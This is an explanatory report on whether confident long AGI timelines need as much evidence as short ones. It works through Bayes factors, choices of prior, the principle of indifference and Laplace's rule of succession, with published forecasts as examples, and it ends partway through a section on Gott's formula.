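# Do confident long AGI timelines need as much evidence as short ones?

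## What an AGI timeline claims, and how the default has moved

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Governments, companies and researchers try to forecast when it will arrive, since many possible preparations take years to work. Their forecasts differ by decades. Someone who expects AGI within a few years usually has to explain why, while someone who expects it towards the end of the century often only has to point out that nobody has built it yet. Does the claim that AGI is decades away need as much evidence as the claim that it is a few years away?

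Part of the difficulty is that "decades away" can mean several things, and some of them are much stronger claims than others.

### A date and a distribution

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives, including the possibility that it never does. The probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasters usually report only a few points of the distribution. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived, and the 80% interval runs from the date for a 10% chance to the date for a 90% chance. Most published timelines have a long right tail, meaning that the probability per year peaks fairly soon and then declines slowly over many decades, because AGI could arrive very late but cannot arrive earlier than now.

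Suppose that two people, Anna and Ben, both answer "2042" when a journalist asks them when AGI will come. Behind the shared answer they might hold these (invented) views at the end of 2026:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | 33% | 4% |
| Date by which the chance reaches 10% | 2030 | 2038 |
| Median | 2042 | 2042 |
| Date by which the chance reaches 90% | 2120 | 2048 |
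| Chance that AGI never arrives | 5% | 1% |

Anna's 80% interval is 90 years long, starting 12 years before her median and ending 78 years after it. She puts the chance of AGI within ten years at about 33%, and Ben puts it at 4%. In this report, a forecast is confident and late if it puts at most about 5% on AGI within the next ten years, and confident and early if it puts at least about 95% on it. Ben's forecast is confident and late. Anna's fits neither category, and neither does a forecast that puts 50% on AGI by 2036, although that one is early.

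If a forecaster gives more than a 10% chance that AGI will never arrive, her 80% interval has no upper end, and if she gives more than a 50% chance, she has no median date.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from quoting a single year. One person might stress that the world could change within a few years, while another stresses that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Both are right under Ord's own probability distribution.

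### How evidence changes a forecast

The credences a person holds before she takes some piece of evidence into account are her prior. Bayes' rule gives the credences she should hold afterwards. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% becomes 1 to 4. Let $H$ be the claim that AGI arrives within ten years and $E$ the evidence:

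$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

The last fraction is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is less than ten years off, and then an AI system completes a month-long software project without help. She thinks the chance of seeing this by now was 60% if AGI is that close and 20% if it is not. The Bayes factor is therefore 3, which moves her odds from 1:4 to 3:4 and her credence to about 43%. A colleague accepts the same likelihoods but starts at 2%, so his odds move from 1:49 to 3:49 and his credence to about 6%. Neither has mishandled the evidence, and the gap between them comes entirely from their priors. A critic who asks only the first forecaster to justify herself therefore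 leaves the colleague's 2% unexamined.

### Late, wide, movable

In conversation, people tend to confuse "long" with "uncertain", so a late forecast sounds modest. It helps to distinguish how late the median is, how many years the distribution covers, how easily new evidence would shift it, and whether the forecaster gives one distribution or a set of them.

Anna and Ben's forecasts show that lateness and width are separate. Width is also separate from how easily a forecast changes. A physicist's forecast of when a particular carbon-14 atom will decay is very wide. The half-life is about 5,700 years, so her 80% interval runs from roughly 870 to 19,000 years from now. Yet nothing she could learn about the atom would change her forecast. Ben's forecast covers barely a decade, but nothing in the table rules out that he got it from one magazine article and would drop it after an afternoon's conversation.

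*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) gives a forecast that separates a probability from how well it would hold up under further investigation. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. He was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He also distinguished between a probability based on "sheer guesswork and avoidance of overconfidence" and one that would be hard to improve on after long study. He guessed that his own would take at least six to twelve months to fall below 10%.

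As for the last property, a forecaster may decline to name a single distribution and say only that the chance of AGI within ten years is between 5% and 40%. Anna has a single distribution, which is wide but gives a chance of exactly 33%.

Someone who says "I'm very uncertain about AGI" could have a wide probability distribution, a fragile one or a set of distributions. None of these commits them to expecting AGI late. Ord, for example, recommends broad timelines on grounds of humility, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five.

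### Which event the forecast is about

Two forecasts with the same date may concern different events. Karnofsky defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. One of his more detailed tests is whether AI can do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. He meant the term to be easier to satisfy than AGI, since a system that enormously sped up scientific research could qualify while lacking many human abilities. Other forecasters ask when AI could fully automate remote work, meaning nearly all the jobs that people do entirely through a computer, which excludes jobs such as nursing and plumbing.

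Some definitions are much more demanding. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* puts the probability at significantly less than 0.1%. It requires AGI to be at least as data-efficient as a person, so the system must be able to learn from one example wherever a human can. A system could take over most office work and still fail that test, so some of the difference between this estimate and others comes from the definition.

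At the opposite end, some scholars hold that AGI is already here. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields at UC San Diego span philosophy, linguistics and data science, argued this in a February 2026 Comment in *Nature*. As Erika Johnson reports for the university, they take general intelligence to require ability across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real competence in each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every task, since no human has either. Nor does a machine have to work like a brain, have a body or surpass people.

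Chen and his colleagues then apply three levels of evidence, of the kind people use to judge one another. The lowest is literacy and adequate conversation. In a separate study from March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The middle level includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his colleagues conclude that frontier models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would hold machines to a standard that almost no person meets.

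Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* objects that this argument is functionalist, because it judges intelligence without regard to any inner state. That is a serious dispute about the word "intelligence", but it has little bearing on a forecast of which tasks AI will be able to do. Such a forecast depends more on which human abilities count. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, Rob Wiblin observed in January 2026 that a new employee gets much better over the first few months in a job, whereas an AI model plateaus quickly. Chen and his colleagues complain that industry leaders judge AGI by profitability and demand things like perfect reliability or instant learning. Steady improvement at work is a less demanding standard than perfect reliability or instant learning, and most people meet it. A definition of AGI as doing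 virtually any cognitive task as well as a human seems to include such improvement, which makes the Comment's conclusion harder to accept under that definition than under the Comment's own.

Ord compares approaching AGI to hiking up into a cloud. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for being inside the cloud, even though they won't be able to say at which step they entered it. He thinks it is already "getting a bit misty", though he would set a somewhat higher threshold for AGI than Chen and his colleagues do.

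Many defences of a late timeline start from the premise that people have tried to build AGI for some seventy years and have not managed it. Whether that premise is true depends on the standard used. By the standard in the *Nature* Comment it is false, because decades of effort have ended in success. If the standard is the kind of economic upheaval Karnofsky described, the premise is true, but the failures are then evidence only against that upheaval, not against the many lesser milestones AI has already reached.

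The standard for AGI also has to stay fixed. If people raise it each time a system meets it, "not yet" will be true every year whether AGI is near or far, so it will have a Bayes factor of 1 and won't change the odds. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a similar complaint about people who forecast early AGI, arguing that the industry's promises concern a poorly defined technology in an undefined future, so almost nobody can check them in the present.

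### How the presumption moved

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described in "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (2025), an essay in her newsletter *Rising Tide*, how the burden of proof had shifted. She recalls that it used to be bold to claim that anything like human-level AI might appear in the first half of this century, and that the claim required strong evidence. Her example is the 8,500-word post in which Karnofsky defends a chance of more than 10% by 2036.

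Karnofsky seems to have written the post expecting resistance. He went through expert surveys and trends in computing power, found neither very informative, and relied mainly on long discussions with three AI researchers about which problems in the field remained open. The list of problems was not clearly long, and none of them clearly needed decades of trial and error. He wrote that he could have given a much lower probability if the list had been longer and more varied. He accepted that a forecast of such extreme change should face "a reasonably high burden of argumentation", though not an overwhelming one, because two transitions of that size had happened in the past 10,000 years. Open Philanthropy itself later called the view "very contentious".

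Arguments for long timelines were sometimes brief. Karnofsky quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who likened worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars and thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off. Karnofsky allowed that Ng could be right about some forms of advanced AI, but had found no systematic argument for the view. Yet anyone who thought the 10% figure was too high had to be more than 90% confident that transformative AI would not arrive by 2036.

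According to Toner, before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, people with "short" timelines thought very advanced AI might come in ten or twenty years, and people with "long" ones saw no evidence that it would come in the next thirty. Now people with short timelines talk about a few years, and many self-described sceptics say ten to twenty. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who once thought AI that could replicate a human worker was decades away, if it came at all, and now think it is about ten years off. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* includes a note to Marcus saying that even ten to twenty years is "not a lot" of time to work on safety.

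The change is larger than it looks from the labels, because many sceptics now believe a stronger claim than the one Karnofsky worked to establish in 2016. A sceptic whose median falls in the early 2040s will normally give AGI by 2036 a probability well over 10%, unless her distribution is as narrow as Ben's. Anna gave it 33%. Karnofsky's threshold was not identical to AGI, but he regarded AGI as the harder of the two to reach.

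Opinion has moved in both directions. According to the Forethought essay, the average forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, fell from about fifty years away to about five over five years. During 2025 it moved later, from July 2031 to November 2033, and by February 2026 experts were shortening their timelines again. Wiblin suspects that each swing in mood is larger than the change in the technology warrants.

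People's presumptions are only indirect evidence about AGI, and people disagree about whether the burden of proof should have shifted along with them. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, thinks it should have. He argues that, given the growth in AI's measured abilities and revenue, very long timelines require a sharp break in the trends, and that predicting one is "hardly a conservative position", though he does not rule it out. A reader commenting on Toner's essay holds that the burden is still on those who forecast fast progress, and cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that current approaches would achieve AGI. That figure bears more on method than on dates, since a researcher can expect today's approaches to stall and still expect something better within fifteen years. Schubert and the reader each place the burden on one camp, but it might instead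 fall on anyone who forecasts AGI, whether early or late, according to how confident they are.

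## How much evidence a confident forecast needs

Suppose a forecaster says she has no idea when AGI will arrive and spreads her probability evenly over the next 1,000 years. Each decade gets 1%, so she is 99% sure that nobody will build AGI in the next ten years. Although her forecast sounds modest because it is so wide, a government planning for that decade would get nearly the same advice from her as from someone who thought AGI was impossible.

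Anna's forecast, with its 90-year interval, gave the next decade 33% because its probability peaked early. If she spread her probability evenly over 200 years, the next decade would get 5%, and if she spread it evenly over 80 years, it would get 12.5%.

People do argue from priors like the thousand-year one. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, thinks reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within five years. A commenter replied that a reasonable prior gives any single decade "way less than 1%", and that people who forecast an early arrival need evidence to overcome it. But if every decade gets less than 1%, this century gets less than 10%. At 0.2% per decade, the probability would take 5,000 years to add up to 100%, unless a large share went to "never".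 Someone with this prior therefore believes a lot about the next few thousand years before looking at any evidence.

### Bayes factors as a measure

One way to compare forecasts is by the Bayes factor needed to move someone from her prior to her forecast. This factor is the odds of the forecast divided by the odds of the prior.

If the probability of AGI's arrival is spread evenly over 80 years, the prior for arrival within ten years is one in eight, or odds of 1:7. Raising that to 50%, or odds of 1:1, takes evidence that is 7 times as probable if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. Lowering it to 5%, or odds of 1:19, takes evidence that is 19/7, or about 2.7, times as probable if AGI doesn't arrive within ten years as if it does. In the table, "for" means evidence that AGI will arrive within ten years, and "against" means evidence that it won't.

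| Prior for the next ten years | To reach 1% | To reach 5% | To reach 50% | To reach 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 5.2 for | 99 for | 1,881 for |
| 2.5% | 2.5 against | 2.1 for | 39 for | 741 for |
| 12.5% | 14 against | 2.7 against | 7 for | 133 for |
| 50% | 99 against | 19 against | none | 19 for |

If the prior is one in eight, a confident early forecast needs far more evidence than a confident late one, because the factor by which evidence must shift the odds is 49 times larger for 95% than for 5%. But a sceptic who says 1% needs twice the factor that an enthusiast who says 50% does. If the prior is one half, 5% and 95% each require a factor of 19. If the prior is 1%, a forecaster needs evidence that AGI is coming even to reach 5%.

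For a prior $p$ between 5% and 95%, the factor needed to reach 95% is $\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^2$ times the factor needed to reach 5%. If the prior is below 5%, a confident late forecast needs no evidence beyond the prior. So whether late forecasts need as much evidence as early ones depends on the prior.

No evidence can be more than 100% probable, so evidence with a factor of 133 must have been less than 1% probable if AGI is more than ten years away. Someone who goes from one in eight to 95% because of today's AI is therefore committed to saying that systems this good would almost never appear more than ten years before AGI.

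The sceptic at 1% has a similar problem. Her evidence is often something that AI can't do yet, such as learning a job the way a new employee does. For that gap to count against AGI within ten years by a factor of 14, she has to think there was at least a 93% chance that AI would have the ability by now if AGI were that close. If she thinks the chance was only 50%, the gap gives her a factor of 2 at most.

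Weak pieces of evidence can add up. Four independent observations that each favor a forecast by a factor of 2 together favor it by a factor of 16. But pieces of evidence are often not independent. If AI improved on two coding tests for the same reason, the two results are little stronger evidence than one, and the same is true of two failures with the same cause.

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky compared his own forecast with a starting point taken from a report that used little more than how long people had been trying to build AGI and how much effort they had put in. The report gave AGI an 8% chance by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky gave more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds for the same dates, for AI able to automate nearly all the work of speeding up science and technology. Moving from the report's figures to his multiplies the odds by about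 1.3, 6.7 and 8. He concluded that there wasn't an enormous burden of proof, which seems right for 2036 but a little generous for the later dates.

Karnofsky was more critical of long timelines in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, published on Marginal Revolution as *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He wrote that specific arguments for a date later than 2100 "seem reasonably close to nonexistent". This is less damaging to long timelines than it sounds, because a prior of 20% by 2100 leaves 80% for later dates and for never. Someone who started with that prior could expect a late arrival without any specific argument for it, but would need one to go much above 80%.

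### What an early forecaster must have ruled out

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, the LessWrong writer Tsvi complains that he can't get people to spell out how they became confident that AGI is near. In a 2026 exchange on the same forum, he gave the example of someone who puts an 80% chance on AGI being more than 15 years away, and five years later puts a 50% chance on its being less than 10 years away. He asked what she had learned in between.

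Both forecasts concern the same date. If she made the first in 2021, she put 80% on AGI arriving after 2036 and 20% on its arriving before. By 2026 she considers the two equally likely. She can't have added any hypotheses in which AGI arrives before 2036, so the hypotheses in which it arrives later must have shrunk from 80 points of her original probability to 20. She has therefore eliminated hypotheses that held at least 60% of her original probability. The figure is higher if some of her early 20% was on the years 2021 to 2026, which have passed without AGI. If 5 points were, the later hypotheses have to shrink to 15.

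In terms of odds, she has gone from 1:4 to 1:1, a Bayes factor of 4. To reach 95% she would have needed a factor of 76. Counting eliminated hypotheses hides the size of this difference, since the count rises only from 60 points to 79. Losing 60% of one's hypotheses sounds drastic, but two independent observations with a factor of 2 each would do it. Losing 79 of the 80 points would take much more evidence.

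Tsvi's question is fair. Anyone who made such an update should be able to name observations that were at least four times as likely if AGI was near as if it was far away. His opponent pointed to the share of people's mental work that AI agents can do or soon will. Tsvi thinks this work turned out to need less general intelligence than people had supposed, so AI's progress on it is nearly as likely if AGI is far away.

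Someone who started at a 20% probability of AGI and now says 5% also needs evidence for the change. Her odds have gone from 1:4 to 1:19, which takes evidence against AGI by a factor of 4.75. That is slightly more than the factor of 4 needed to go from 20% to 50%. Five years without AGI provide part of that evidence, but she needs other evidence for the rest.

Tsvi thinks that ten years ago he would have given less than about 2% to AGI within five or ten years. He now gives it about 5%, which raises the odds by a factor of roughly 2.6. He also holds that the burden of proof is on people who make confident predictions rather than defaulting to broad uncertainty. But if his 5% covers ten years, he is 95% confident that AGI won't arrive in that time, and the 2% he started from needs a defence as much as anyone's prior does. He may not want to rely on the 5% figure, since in *Views on when AGI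 comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* he was reluctant to give probabilities, partly because a single number mixes things he has models of with things he doesn't.

### The case for asking more of early forecasts

"AGI within ten years" is a more specific claim than "not within ten years", which covers every later date and the possibility that AGI never arrives. This is a good reason to start below even odds for the first claim. How far below is less clear, because probability can't be spread evenly over an endless future. Each decade would get zero, and the total would never reach 100%, so some decades have to get more than others.

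Chappell would give a higher probability to decades in which AI has just made surprising progress and a fair number of experts think superintelligence could follow. The sceptical commenter answered with the example of Ada Lovelace, who wrote notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer in 1843. The field must have seemed to be moving fast to her too, yet the first general-purpose electronic computer came a hundred years later. Chappell replied that people in the 1840s should have thought their own time more promising than an average decade, and could still have been about 99% sure of soon hitting an obstacle. His argument needs only the remaining 1%, so the reply defends his modest claim well, but it doesn't support a forecast of 50%.

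Karnofsky discusses a more extreme version, in which the small window is a century. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and the chance that any one of them is the most important is tiny. He answers that this century isn't a random draw, because people today are among the very earliest if humanity has billions of years ahead of it. He thinks this makes a chance of about one in 1,000 reasonable. His own estimate is still about 100 times higher, and he accepts that this leaves him with a burden of proof. He then gives further reasons to think this century is unusual. For example, the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

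Some late forecasts also need more evidence because they are specific. Ben put 80% on the ten years from 2038 to 2048. If the prior for a ten-year window is one in eight, he needs evidence that raises the odds by a factor of 28, four times the factor needed for a forecast of 50% by 2036. Only forecasters who say "not soon" and leave the date open avoid this requirement. If the prior is one in eight because the window is short, a critic can't also cite the short window to ask for more than the factors in the table.

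Another argument is that AGI could be delayed in many ways. During Tsvi's dialogue with Demski, an audience member compared the debate to whack-a-mole, because Tsvi would name a shortcoming of language models, Demski would suggest a way around it, and Tsvi would name another. At some point, the audience member said, Demski should expect shortcomings that nobody has thought of yet. If ten independent obstacles each had a 90% chance of being overcome within ten years, the chance of overcoming all ten in that time would be only about 35%.

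Demski answered that capabilities researchers can fail repeatedly and keep trying. They also don't have to solve every problem themselves, because AI that was good enough at AI research could take over. Obstacles are also rarely independent when the same money and computing power go into all of them.

There can also be many ways for AGI to arrive early. Tsvi's opponent in the 2026 exchange thought that present methods might be enough, that AI engineers might help find one or two missing ideas, or that AI might transform the world without being good at truly new problems (though that would arguably not be AGI). Three independent routes with a 20% chance each would give a 49% chance that at least one works. Counting the routes settles very little without estimates of their probabilities.

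Tsvi's *Views on when AGI comes* gives a version of the argument that is harder to answer, in which many of the missing insights have to come one after another. Suppose researchers need six more ideas, and each takes four years on average after the previous one. Under a simple model of random discovery, they have about a 4% chance of finding all six within ten years. If only four ideas are missing, the chance is 24%. A confident late forecast based on this argument therefore requires knowing roughly how many ideas are missing, and Tsvi holds only "not super strongly" that any are.

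The sceptic in Chappell's comments also cited the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, this means that a claim with a low prior needs a large Bayes factor, so it doesn't help decide how low the prior should be. He argued for a low prior because he thought superintelligence would be the most extreme progress imaginable. But someone who expects superintelligence in 2100 expects the same extreme progress. The extremity is a reason to doubt that superintelligence will ever happen, but it bears less on which decade it would happen in.

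A second commenter denied that AGI within 100 years was even as extraordinary as Scotland winning the next football World Cup would be. He suggested a 25% chance for the century. Divided evenly, that is 2.5% per decade, or 0.5% for the next decade after a fivefold cut for caution. His estimate supports taking AGI seriously, as he intended, but it also shows how much evidence a forecast of early AGI might need, since going from 2.5% to 50% means multiplying the odds by 39.

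A critic can set the standard of evidence so high that nobody could meet it. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from early 2026, criticizes many short timelines for a "thorough lack of any evidence", using "evidence" as advocates of evidence-based policy do. By that standard there is probably little evidence for long timelines either, so everyone has only a prior to go on. Karnofsky worries that rules of this sort are too general. Some people may really live in the most important century, and a rule that would reliably lead them to deny it is a bad rule. But a very lenient rule would lead people in many ordinary centuries to think theirs was the most important, so his objection counts against refusing to update but not against starting with a low prior.

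It is hard to use the recent record as a reason to shift every AI forecast later, though some people discount early forecasts because AI has a reputation for hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Perhaps their forecasts should be shifted later, since by the same ratio something they expect in five years might take 15. The predictions Todd scored were mostly about near-term progress, not AGI.

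### Allowing for a mistake

A commenter urged Chappell's critic to leave some room for being wrong about whether current AI is relevant to superintelligence, since the question is hard and other smart people disagree. This suggests a second way to measure how demanding a forecast is, by how sure the forecaster must be of her argument. Suppose she has an argument that, if sound, shows AGI won't arrive within ten years. If it is unsound, her probability that AGI will arrive in that time goes back to one in eight. She has to be 60% sure that the argument is sound to end at 5%, and 92% sure to end at 1%.

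If she instead hears an argument that AGI certainly *will* arrive within ten years, she has to be 43% sure of it to end at a forecast of 50%, and 94% sure to end at 95%. By this measure, a forecast of 1% is almost as demanding as one of 95%, because it requires 92% confidence in the argument behind it, and few arguments about the future of a technology deserve that much.

### Forecasts that people actually make

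Arguments about the burden of proof often compare a modest late forecast with an extreme early one. One LessWrong user did put about 95% on AGI by 2028, but other early forecasts are less confident. Tsvi reports that Demski put about 50% on rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Demski held this figure loosely, since his median had moved between a few years and several decades depending on whom he had talked to last. A commenter on Forethought's essay cites the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of early AGI, as an example of a wide distribution.

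Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is closer to the threshold for a confident early forecast. In February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He left about 5% for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and another 5% for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars.

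His first reservation points to a real asymmetry. A war could delay AGI by a decade, but apart from an unexpected discovery, it is difficult to think of an equally sudden event that would bring it forward by one. Amodei also says he put the probability at about 50% in 2019. If he meant the same event, he has needed evidence since then that multiplied his odds by 9. Someone who started at one in eight would need evidence that multiplied their odds by 63 to reach the same forecast.

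Many forecasts aren't confident in either direction. Most of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expect AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. If a forecaster with that median thought AGI had the same chance of arriving each year, given that it hadn't already arrived, they would put the chance of AGI in the next ten years at about 25%.

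The next table compares four of the forecasts from two starting points, probability spread evenly over 80 years and over 1,000. It allows for the length of each window, since 50% within four years is a stronger claim than 50% within ten. The sceptical essay is the Effective Altruism Forum one that gives AGI less than a 0.1% chance by 2032. The comparison is rough because the forecasts don't all concern the same event.

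| Forecast | Factor from an 80-year spread | Factor from a 1,000-year spread |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical essay: under 0.1% within seven years | over 96 against | over 7 against |
| Tsvi: 5%, read as within ten years | 2.7 against | 5.2 for |
| Demski: 50% within about four years | 19 for | 249 for |
| Amodei: 90% within ten years | 63 for | 891 for |

Starting from the 80-year spread, the essay's forecast needs the most evidence of the four, followed by Amodei's. The essay uses a strict definition of AGI, which would justify a lower prior and so reduce the evidence needed. But even someone who began by spreading the probability of AGI evenly over the next thousand years would need evidence against AGI arriving that soon to get down to 0.1%, and evidence for it to get up to Tsvi's 5%.

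## Why equal weighting depends on how the future is divided

A prior that spreads the probability of AGI evenly over the next 80 years gives the next decade more than twelve times as much probability as one that spreads it evenly over 1,000 years. Both priors treat all years alike, so either can seem neutral. They rest on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when no evidence favours one of them. The University of Leeds' *Justified belief and possible worlds* uses the example of a roulette wheel with 37 pockets, where each number gets a probability of 1/37.

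Equal weighting is safest when someone has designed the outcomes to be equally likely. Norton's *Problems for Probability* gives the example of dice, which people make as perfect cubes and roll vigorously so that every face has the same chance. Nobody has arranged the possible dates of AGI this way, so a forecaster has to decide which possibilities to treat as equal.

### The cube factory

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory to show how much this decision matters. As Schwarz describes it in *Simplicity and indifference*, the factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nobody outside knows anything else about them. How likely is the next cube to have a side of at most 1 cm?

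Sides of up to 1 cm make up half the range of lengths, so the answer seems to be 1/2. But a cube with a 1 cm side has a volume of 1 cm³, and the volumes run up to 8 cm³, so the answer also seems to be 1/8. Someone who thinks about the area of a face, which runs up to 4 cm², gets 1/4.

The principle of indifference supports all of these answers to the same question about the same cubes, because it requires equal weights but doesn't specify whether to put them on lengths, areas or volumes. This is called partition dependence. Equal weighting gives different answers when people divide the same possibilities differently.

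### An endless future

Unlike the cubes, which have a maximum size, the future has no known last year. Spreading probability evenly over endless decades fails because each decade would get zero, and so would the total. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti was willing to give up the axiom that forces the total to zero, but this doesn't help a forecaster much, because the chance of AGI within any finite period, even a million years, would still be zero.

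So she has to choose a last year or let the probability decline. Suppose she lets it decline at a steady rate, so that half the remaining probability always falls within the next $h$ years. If $h$ is 50, the next decade gets 13%, and if $h$ is 500, it gets 1.4%. Ignorance about AI gives her no reason to prefer one value of $h$ to the other. Setting aside some probability for "never" doesn't help, since she still has to divide up the rest.

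### Years or factors of ten

Suppose two forecasters, Carla and Dan, agree that AGI will arrive between 1 and 1,000 years from now and claim to know nothing else. Carla gives every year the same weight. Dan doesn't know the order of magnitude, so he gives every factor of ten the same weight.

| Time until AGI | Carla: equal weight per year | Dan: equal weight per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 years | 0.9% | 33% |
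| 10 to 100 years | 9% | 33% |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 90% | 33% |
| Median | about 500 years | about 32 years |

Carla has a confident late forecast and Dan doesn't, although neither has looked at any evidence. Moving from Carla's probability for the first row to Dan's would take a Bayes factor of 55. Both forecasts are hard to call neutral, because Carla is 90% sure that AGI is more than a century away and Dan thinks there is a one in three chance that it is less than ten years away.

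Both forecasts also depend on where the range starts and ends. If Carla and Dan move the last year from 1,000 to 1,000,000, Carla's chance for the next ten years falls a thousandfold, to 0.0009%, while Dan's falls only to 17%. Dan's forecast is more sensitive to the start of the range. If the last year stays at 1,000 but the range starts one month from now instead of one year, his chance for the next ten years rises to 51%, while Carla's barely changes.

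Dan has also chosen, less obviously, to count from today. AI research is usually dated from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, about 70 years ago. If Dan counts from then, his range for AGI runs from 70 to 1,070 years of effort. Equal weight per factor of ten then gives the next ten years only 4.9%, so this is also a confident forecast that AGI will come late.

The forum commenter who gave any single decade "way less than 1%" was reasoning much as Carla does. He is right that if there are 1,000 possible decades, their average probability can't be more than 0.1%. But the next decade is the first of them, and any prior that declines over time gives the first decade more than the average. The number of possible decades also depends on which cut-off one chooses.

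His argument would also have worked just as well in 1926, before anyone had built an electronic computer. This doesn't refute it, since people who give every decade 1% will be wrong about only one decade. But to justify his low figure, he needs a reason to think that superintelligence is a problem on the scale of thousands of years. There may be such a reason, but it would have to be about how hard the problem is, not how many decades there are.

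### Laplace's rule of succession

Carla's forecast doesn't account for past failed attempts to build AGI. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a way to learn from such a record. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the rule follows from two assumptions: each trial succeeds independently with the same unknown probability $p$, and before the first trial every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

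The chance that the first $n$ trials all fail is then the average of $(1-p)^n$ over all values of $p$, which is $1/(n+1)$. Dividing the chance of $n+m$ failures by the chance of $n$ failures gives

$$P(\text{next } m \text{ trials fail} \mid \text{first } n \text{ failed}) = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Laplace's example was the sunrise. He thought the Earth was 5,000 years old, so the sun had risen 1,826,213 times, and the rule gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that it would rise the next day. Critics found these odds absurdly low, but Laplace had immediately added that they were only for someone who knew nothing about why the sun rises, and that people who did know should be far more confident. The same caution applies to AGI, because the rule leaves out everything researchers know about how AI works.

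Davidson applied the rule to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, the Open Philanthropy report whose figures Karnofsky used as a starting point. Davidson treated each year since 1956 as a trial and counted 64 failures by 2020. The rule then gave a 65/81 chance that AGI would not arrive in the next 16 years either, which left a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

He then looked at what the rule would have implied at the start, in 1956. It gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however a trial is defined. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI within ten years would have been 10/11, or 91%. With two-year trials, the decade contains only five trials and the chance is 5/6, or 83%. With one-month trials, it contains 120 and the chance is over 99%. The length of a trial is not evidence about AI, so changing it shouldn't change the answer. All three figures are also far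 too high for an ambitious research project.

Once there is a long record of failure, the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast. After 70 years without AGI, the rule gives the next ten years a 12.2% chance with two-year trials, 12.3% with one-year trials and 12.5% with monthly ones. Davidson argues, though, that the early optimism still matters, because anyone who starts too optimistic will remain so after updating on the failures. His revised model lowers the chance of success on the first trial.

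The starting date makes much more difference. If Davidson starts counting in 2000, roughly when people could first afford the computing power he thought comparable to a human brain's, Laplace's rule gives a 43% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. If he starts in 1800, it gives 7%, because there are many more years without AGI.

### Two clocks for the same record

When trials are very short, Laplace's rule turns into something simpler. Let $C_1$ be the effort that people have already put into AGI and $C_2$ the total they will have put in by some later date. Then

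$$P(\text{no AGI by } C_2 \mid \text{none by } C_1) = \frac{C_1}{C_2}$$

The astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed the same formula for predicting how long things last. If people observe something at a random point in its lifetime, the fraction of its lifetime that has passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Its total lifetime will exceed $C_2$ only if that fraction is smaller than $C_1/C_2$, which has probability $C_1/C_2$.

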